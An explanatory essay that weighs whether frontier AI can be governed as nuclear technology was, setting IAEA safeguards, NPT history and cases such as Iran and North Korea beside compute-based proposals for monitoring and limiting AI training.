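# The case that frontier AI can be governed as nuclear technology was

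## How nuclear technology is controlled and how frontier AI is built

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers, company heads and officials argue that governments can govern it because it resembles nuclear technology: few developers build it, they need large and visible computing facilities, a handful of firms make the chips, and the prospect of catastrophe frightens some of the people in charge. By governable, they mean that rival states can agree on limits, monitor them and mostly keep to them over years. Nuclear technology is controlled through a treaty that obliges most states to let an agency count a scarce material. Building frontier AI takes chips, electricity and a very long calculation that produces a computer file.

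### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. Only a few isotopes (variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons) can sustain this reaction, and the two that matter most in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. In discussions of weapons, "fissile material" means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining this material as the hardest step in making a bomb, and design and assembly as relatively simple. Both elements are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

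Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. This is hard because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their mass. Plants usually convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle, which is richer in uranium-235, passes on to the next machine. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them.

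The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to weapon-usable uranium. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium is considered highly enriched at 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium usually has at least 90%, although a skilled builder with enough material could make a weapon from any highly enriched uranium. The two uses require similar equipment, and Baker points out that an operator can rearrange reactor-fuel centrifuges to produce weapon-usable uranium.

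Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when an atom of uranium-238 captures a neutron and then turns, through two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. It stays in the spent fuel, among intensely radioactive waste products, until a reprocessing plant separates it. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, the plant can separate it by ordinary chemistry, but the radiation forces operators to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) traces reprocessing to the American weapons programme of the Second World War, which used some of the recovered plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Civilian interest came later, from an unfounded worry that the world would run short of cheap uranium for power stations.

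### The agency and the treaty

Enrichment and reprocessing can serve power stations or bombs, so governments chose to permit the peaceful use and count the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does the counting. Its statute, quoted in its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), directs it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it provides does not further any military purpose.

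The second task got its present scope from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Every other party agrees not to make or acquire such weapons, and accepts IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty does not require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, but each has volunteered some civilian material or facilities, from which the IAEA chooses what to inspect.

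### Safeguards at one plant

"Safeguards" is the IAEA's word for its system of declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. For example, when a state without nuclear weapons decides to build a plant that presses plutonium and uranium oxide powder into reactor fuel, it must immediately send the IAEA early design information. Until the rules changed in 1992, the deadline was 180 days before nuclear material entered the building. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building during and after construction, and divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays.

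Once the plant is running, the operator keeps books on its plutonium much as a bank keeps books on money. Each arrival, shipment and loss gets an entry, and the state passes the accounts on to the IAEA. From time to time, typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring what is actually there while inspectors verify the result. The IAEA then looks at the gap between the books and the inventory, which it calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

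MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is the material added, Y is the material removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose the plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg in finished fuel. According to its records, it should have 350 kg left. If the operator finds 349 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg.

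Whether that kilogram matters depends on the kind of plant. If the plant handles material only in sealed, countable items such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem, perhaps an accounting mistake. Plants that handle powder are harder to account for, because some of it lodges in pipes and filters and every scale has an error. The IAEA therefore compares the MUF with the uncertainty expected from good measurement. Its published values for that uncertainty are 0.3% for a plant making uranium fuel, 0.5% for one making plutonium fuel and 1% for one reprocessing plutonium. The imaginary plant took in 500 kg, and 0.5% of that is 2.5 kg, so a missing kilogram is unremarkable, but eight missing kilograms would be more than three times the expected error.

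Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The values differ by material:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
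| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |

These amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, and they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The two enriched-uranium figures date from at least 1980. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who found them in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published that year. Baker cites critics who think the thresholds are too high and that a weapon could need only between an eighth and half as much material.

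Material is harder to account for at large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two inventories, the expected 1% uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Someone could remove a little at a time and try to hide the loss within the measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". The IAEA's list of concealment methods also includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection.

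Besides reading the accounts, inspectors count and weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Baker explains that they divide their effort between quick, rough measurements of many containers, which will reveal if a few have been emptied, and precise measurements of a random sample, which will reveal if a little has been taken from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Even a false declaration helps inspectors somewhat, because the state has to invent detailed figures that agree with one another and with whatever an inspector may find.

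Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal joins the parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Simple seals carry a unique number and surface pattern that are hard to counterfeit. Electronic seals monitor a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and log every opening. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. A broken seal may have been broken by accident, so inspectors have to measure the material again to check whether any is missing.

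How soon inspectors need to return depends on how fast a state could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for unirradiated powders like those in the fuel plant, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. According to Baker, inspections at a plant typically follow a cycle of one, three or twelve months, with additional visits at random times. Some critics think this cycle is out of date because modern plants can enrich uranium faster than those in use when the IAEA set its goals.

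When the figures do not add up, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. It can repeat measurements or request a special inspection with wider access. If serious doubts remain, it can report the state to the UN Security Council on the grounds that it cannot verify compliance, without having to prove that a weapons programme exists. The NPT sets no penalties, so other governments then decide what to do. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

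### Undeclared sites and nuclear exports

Accounting for nuclear material at declared plants does little to expose undeclared ones. In the early 1990s, governments learned that Iraq had come close to a weapon by using secret facilities. They responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger safeguards agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Adoption is voluntary, and 144 states had a protocol in force at the end of 2025. These states must report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuges, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice and subject to some conditions, and may swab surfaces there to test for particles of uranium or plutonium. They still have to know where to look, and Baker concludes that the IAEA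 relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies for this.

The member states of a separate body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, coordinate their rules for exporting nuclear goods. One part of the group's guidelines covers nuclear items: uranium and plutonium, reactors, reprocessing plants and the equipment made specially for them. The other covers dual-use goods, which are equipment, materials and software that have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to building a bomb. The IAEA publishes the guidelines at the members' request but does not belong to the group.

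### Training a frontier model

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, or images and sound turned into numbers, and calculates what should come next. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that store what it has learned in training. Developers write the program that sets the weights during training, rather than writing the weights themselves.

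The work runs on specialised chips, mostly descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers, that can do many multiplications at once. One chip can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Developers install thousands of them in a data centre, a building with the power supply and cooling they need, and connect them with fast cables so that they can work together on one calculation.

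At the start of a training run, the weights are random and the model outputs gibberish. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and compares the prediction with the actual next token. It then calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. This process repeats across trillions of tokens.

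The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For each weight and token, making the prediction costs about two operations and working out the correction about four. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one manages 40% of its top speed. Ten thousand of them would finish in a little over 17 days, and a single chip would need about 475 years. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the count.)

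In a second phase, developers train the model on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. This phase turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Like the first phase, it uses compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as researchers find better model designs, cleaner data and less wasteful training methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute that level requires. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the run above needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^24 on the same chips.

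### Running the finished model

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly.

Running the model takes far less compute than training it. The weights are no longer being corrected, so each token takes only about two operations per weight. A thousand-word answer takes the example model roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP, about one twenty-billionth of the training run. A few chips with enough memory to hold the weights can run it. The total compute still adds up when millions of people use a model at once, or when it writes long chains of intermediate reasoning before each answer, as many recent models do.

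Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. These developers can monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests, and change or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Users can run these models on their own machines and train them further on data they choose, usually using a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

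## The argument and its premises

A finished model copies as easily as any other file, so the case for governing frontier AI rests on what has to happen before the file exists. In steps, it runs:

1. Governments agreed on limits to nuclear technology, monitored them, and mostly kept to them for decades.
2. Five features made that possible. Few actors could build a weapon, every weapon needed a scarce material, the plants that made the material were hard to hide, few suppliers sold the equipment, and leaders feared catastrophe enough to accept limits.
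3. Frontier AI has the same features. Few developers can build it, training takes enormous amounts of compute, the data centres are large and visible, a handful of firms make the chips, and some of the people in charge are afraid of what they are building.
4. So governments can govern frontier AI too.

Step 2 is the hardest to check because it is a claim about causes, and there is only one nuclear age to test it against. The five features may have helped without being enough. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the nonproliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. If that is right, the list needs a sixth feature, and step 3 requires evidence that AI has it too.

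The conclusion is also modest, because "governable" allows for some cheating and does not imply that the limits are wise. If rival states agreed that developers must report every large training run, and mostly complied, frontier AI would be governable in this sense even if one of the reported models later did great harm.

### Monitoring, spread and restraint

Step 4 can mean at least three things, and they do not need the same premises.

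The monitoring claim is the weakest. It holds that outsiders can find large AI projects and check what they are doing. Finding them depends on developers needing chips that someone can count and buildings that someone can see. It helps if few firms make the chips, because their sales records show where the chips went. More developers would make monitoring more expensive but not impossible. Fear hardly matters for finding a data centre, since a satellite can photograph it without the owner's consent, but it matters more for checking, because somebody has to let the inspectors in. Baker expected in 2023 that states would accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, since they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

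According to the spread claim, governments can keep the number of actors with frontier AI small for a useful time. This depends heavily on the few firms that make advanced chips. If they turn a customer away, and nobody can reach the frontier without those chips, the customer stays behind. The leaders do not have to restrain themselves, since the United States and China could race each other and still keep chips from everyone else. But the spread claim, unlike the monitoring claim, also requires finished models to stay with their developers. If someone steals the weights or a developer publishes them, people who could never have trained the model can get it.

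The strongest claim is the restraint claim, that governments can hold the leading developers, and themselves, to limits. Chip scarcity helps less here, because a government that controls the chip supply cannot be denied chips. Leaders have to want the limits, expect their rivals to keep them, and have a response ready if a rival breaks them. Fear of catastrophe matters most to this part of the argument. Monitoring also matters, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that the political feasibility of an agreement can hinge on whether the parties can verify it. But even a government that can see its rival's data centres clearly may decide to build bigger ones.

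### Resemblance and mechanism

People argue from nuclear technology to AI in two different ways. Some argue from resemblance, listing what the technologies have in common and inferring that what worked for one will work for the other. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, describes nuclear energy as a dual-use technology with global reach and catastrophic potential, which therefore needed forms of governance that no nation could provide alone, much as AI does today.

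Those features explain why governments might want an international agency, but they do not show that one would work. Dangerous pathogens are also dual-use, cross borders and could kill on a vast scale, yet the Biological Weapons Convention has no global agency to conduct inspections and enforce it, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*.

Resemblance can also lead to the opposite policy, since anyone who takes the bomb as the model may well conclude that they should build advanced AI first. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of others, and some of her examples have nothing to do with restraint. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI. The following year the US energy secretary,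 Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

An argument from mechanism starts from the premise that making the dangerous technology takes a particular input that is scarce, countable and handled by few parties. Anyone who tracks the input can therefore find the makers, and anyone who withholds it can stop them. Nuclear weapons are one case where this worked, so the argument doesn't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike overall. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about inspecting data centres, claims that tracking a single scarce resource, whether fissile material or chips, covers most of the risk.

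*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the relevant parallels between nuclear material and advanced chips. Both take a lot of capital to produce, come in measurable quantities and have concentrated supply chains. The paper also draws comparisons with the chemical weapons regime, which targets the precursors used to make the weapons, and with banks, which like compute providers are intermediaries through which regulated activity has to pass. Hatz finds the same approach in a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing compute. They concede that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They draw on the nuclear case mainly for the logic of controlling an input.

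Klyman and Piliero's article is a good test of this version of the argument because they believe the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. They list ten traits that belong only to AI, including that it is general-purpose, that private companies lead its development, that it can resemble human intelligence, and that it has not yet caused mass deaths. These four traits don't make chips harder to count, although the absence of mass deaths probably weakens the fear that the restraint claim needs.

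Other items on the list are more damaging: AI development is decentralised, models are often openly available, and the technology is becoming much cheaper. The more this is the case, the less useful it is to monitor a few big buyers of chips. Even so, Klyman and Piliero accept that advanced models need a finite physical input and that controls on it could limit who builds them. They disagree with the optimists mostly about what happens once a model exists, because they consider it next to impossible to prevent its spread or misuse. This is a serious objection to the spread claim but has little bearing on the monitoring claim.

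Nuclear and AI inspections also differ in what an inspector can learn. A nuclear power station can run without anyone making bomb-grade material, so an inspector who finds some has reason for suspicion. Klyman and Piliero see no such line between civilian and weapons use in AI, because a system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no equivalent that can be counted or measured. It also argues that judging these capabilities, unlike making physical checks, requires an inspector as capable as the party under inspection.

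This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits what models can do. The argument is weaker against a treaty that limits how much compute developers use, because an inspector can count chips without understanding the model they are training. But such a treaty limits danger only indirectly, and only to the extent that compute is a good indicator of danger.

The argument from mechanism therefore survives most differences between AI and nuclear technology, but it fails outright if developers can reach the frontier without the scarce input, however much else the two technologies have in common. An argument from resemblance, by contrast, becomes only a little weaker with each new difference.

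### Who holds the optimistic view

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the case on the "detectability, quantifiability and concentration" of frontier training, and uses it to support designs for an international agency and a treaty on chips. By his count, the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, since many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

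Critics of an IAEA for AI object that AI is intangible software. Belfield agrees that the trained model is intangible, but argues that training is not, because it takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. He therefore wants governments to act before and during training, much as the IAEA monitors enrichment as well as the enriched uranium.

Belfield's confidence depends on the assumption that training compute will keep growing. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 10,000 times as much as the company's much earlier GPT-2. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, and would need a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford it, so regulators would have to deal with only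 the very largest technology firms and their partners.

Belfield lists the developments that would make his proposals "much less motivating":

- Scaling laws might fail. These are the regularities by which models improve as developers add compute and data. If they broke down, the biggest training runs might no longer produce the most capable models.
- Developers might struggle to concentrate enough electricity in one place, which would count against the huge sites he expects.
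- Algorithms might improve significantly, so that a smaller and cheaper run would do.
- Distributed training might advance, allowing developers to split a run among many sites.

He treats these as ways the future could surprise him, but the item about algorithms is a matter of degree. Algorithms improve all the time, and he does not say how much improvement would be too much.

Baker's optimism is narrower. It concerns only the verification of rules on AI development that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker leaves aside whether states could or should agree on such rules. The method is also unusual. For each obstacle that AI verification would probably meet, such as secrecy, cost or missing legal powers, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that succeeded despite a similar or greater one, rather than comparing the technologies feature by feature.

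Baker's conclusion is "qualified optimism", subject to two conditions that Baker calls "tall orders". Governments would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to have a limited inspection system already in place that they could strengthen when the politics allowed.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considers the comparison between nuclear material and compute better than many people think. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips) and one ASML (the Dutch company whose machines print them), while there are nine nuclear powers. This comparison is not quite fair, since it sets suppliers against owners of weapons. Belfield compares the number of manufacturers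 in each industry, and that count supports the same conclusion.

Brundage is much less hopeful about restraint. When he wrote, Iran was being bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about its nuclear programme, so good information had not settled the conflict. He also thinks inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but that the top hundred would be much harder to monitor and the top thousand harder still.

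Breakout time is the interval between deciding to build a nuclear weapon and having one. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at about a year, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he does not claim to know.

Baker and Brundage have since worked on the engineering. Both co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) assesses whether each of 24 tools the IAEA uses could be applied to AI. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. All of this work concerns the monitoring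 claim, and someone could accept it in full and still doubt that the leading powers will ever agree to limits.

Public figures tend to be vaguer. Belfield recalls that when the UN secretary-general, the Pope, several companies and others called for an IAEA for AI in 2023, nobody had yet made a substantive proposal. More recent calls for a global body do not necessarily rely on the nuclear comparison. The newsletter *Look to the Skies* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has backed a "global standards body" and Bill Gates a new global organisation for AI. The newsletter itself prefers civil aviation as a model, arguing that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life.

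### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear field. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, security and strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Her central finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely similar.

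Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues turn mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from trying to gain dominance. Others look for warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals would reject an AI agreement that tried to do the same. Others use the history to make bold ideas respectable. Statesmen of the 1940s seriously discussed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for new technologies. Hatz adds that differences can also be instructive, for example by showing that a policy that worked for nuclear technology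 would fail for AI.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the comparison useless, but it gives much less support to step 4, because a borrowed concept or a warning from 1946 can be valuable even if frontier AI turns out to be ungovernable. In the literature, only the work on controlling inputs bears directly on the conclusion, and that work does depend on chips being scarce and countable.

Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case, and works that make no explicit recommendations for AI. That makes sense for a review of lessons, but it favours authors who found one. We therefore cannot tell from the 43 works how many researchers looked at the comparison and gave up on it.

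## How well nuclear technology was governed

Defenders of the first premise, about nuclear history, usually point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. There are nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which introduces the latest yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

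In 1963 it seemed possible that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Asked whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He imagined an American president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

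Comparing today's nine nuclear-armed states with the 25 Kennedy warned of overstates the regime's success. He was seeking support for a treaty he hoped the Senate would approve, and his warning applied only if countries failed to agree on a test ban. Later that year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones, so nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, but that is also a comparison with a world nobody has observed.

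Baker counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Six of them probably had a weapon before the NPT entered into force in 1970, if we include Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. The other four, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, followed in the next 56 years. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly after the treaty, although the timing alone cannot show that the treaty was the cause.

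### Fifty years of construction

| Step | Year | Years after 1945 | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bombs | 1945 | 0 | 1 |
| IAEA founded | 1957 | 12 | 3 |
| NPT in force | 1970 | 25 | 6 |
| Model Additional Protocol approved | 1997 | 52 | 8 |

(The last column includes Israel from the late 1960s, and counts Pakistan in 1997 although it first tested a weapon the following year.)

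In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the Vienna historian Röhrlich draws on her history of the IAEA to show that little of nuclear governance was a straightforward response to danger. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, he wanted to share civilian technology and prevent proliferation. But he also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw attention away from its military uses, and shape the new world order. Röhrlich concludes that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

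The negotiating history supports Baker's argument. In the early years, governments would have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. The large uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. They agreed only after the nuclear-weapon states volunteered some of their own civilian plants for inspection. In the first Soviet-American arms treaties of the 1970s, the Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites. All the strongest verification systems in Baker's review grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, inspected research reactors before it inspected whole fuel cycles.

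Weak nuclear agreements did get stronger, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks a weak AI agreement would be worth having. The slow pace is much less encouraging. Governments took 25 years to bring the NPT into force, and in that time five states besides the United States acquired nuclear weapons. It took another 27 years, and a near miss in Iraq, to produce a serious method for looking for secret sites.

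### The record of verification

Baker examined how well verification has worked in three kinds of nuclear agreement, looking at the strongest widely used system for each. For nonproliferation, this is the standard safeguards agreement together with the Additional Protocol. For limits on American and Russian weapons, it is the inspections and data exchanges under three treaties: the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, START I and New START. For test bans, it is a worldwide network of sensors that pick up the sound waves, ground tremors and airborne particles from an explosion. None of these systems has had a known major failure. The test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

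How impressive this record is depends on how often states tried to cheat. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while an Additional Protocol applied to it. Acting partly on tips from other governments, the IAEA took swabs at three suspected sites and at each found particles of man-made uranium that Iran struggled to explain. That is one success, and a system that caught only half of such programmes would have a 50% chance of catching the first. Baker therefore calls the protocol "nearly untested". The IAEA has also been cautious in its conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had any undeclared nuclear material.

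It is also unknown whether inspectors under the arms treaties would have noticed an arsenal far above the agreed limits, because neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have kept one. The only allegation of secret and serious cheating under the three inspected treaties came 26 years after the missile ban took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a prohibited missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in this case. The United States eventually left the treaty over the missile.

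The lack of attempts may be an achievement, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it has a reason not to try. The best evidence for this comes from the older safeguards, which have been running for about 50 years. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these safeguards, and no state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT.

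But the same safeguards failed to detect undeclared facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. The safeguards were never designed to find such things. Experts who have tried to explain this gap suggest that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to spot secret facilities and report them, though Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence.

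A secret programme could also have succeeded without anyone outside it knowing. Baker doubts there are many such programmes. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reason to let others know it has one, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid.

### Five hard cases

India never joined the NPT. It made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries to use their help for peaceful purposes, and when it tested the device in 1974, it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not agreed to let inspectors monitor that reactor, so the failure was in the export rules, not in the inspections. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

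Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared sites regularly. After Israel bombed one of Iraq's safeguarded reactors in 1981, Iraq worked in secret to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned how close it had come to a weapon only after it invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers than any safeguards agreement does.

The accounting worked in North Korea. Soon after the country accepted safeguards in 1992, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy failed to settle the matter. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, though other states disputed the procedure, and it tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

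Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the IAEA concluded only several years later that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. By then Syria was in civil war, and little diplomacy followed.

Iran's case is the longest and has tested nearly every part of the system. The older safeguards failed to reveal its secret facilities, which became public in 2002. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and much closer inspection. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran openly expanded enrichment, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors continued to visit its declared enrichment plants, and the IAEA still published estimates of the uranium there.

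Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the last of these estimates, which was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. Iran maintained that its programme was civilian. Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between civilian and weapons use, but Röhrlich finds in her history that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where that line was.

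On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. Israel attacked Iran before the visit, starting a 12-day war that the United States joined by striking nuclear sites. Inspectors have still not seen the plant. According to Libnanews, the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

### The regime in late 2026

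The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack once more. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, though they visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi appealed for immediate access at a UN Security Council meeting (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By 13 November the agency had reduced its request to "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Less than a week later, at the agency's board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

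Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war is permanently over and Iran's demands are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Grossi acknowledged that the IAEA had been unable to track the enriched uranium at the attacked sites for about 18 months, and so could not confirm that Iran's activities were peaceful. He had also seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants. Libnanews rightly cautions that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

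The strikes may have destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also left the IAEA unable to determine the amount, composition or location of the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before the strikes, the agency could state the size of that stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram.

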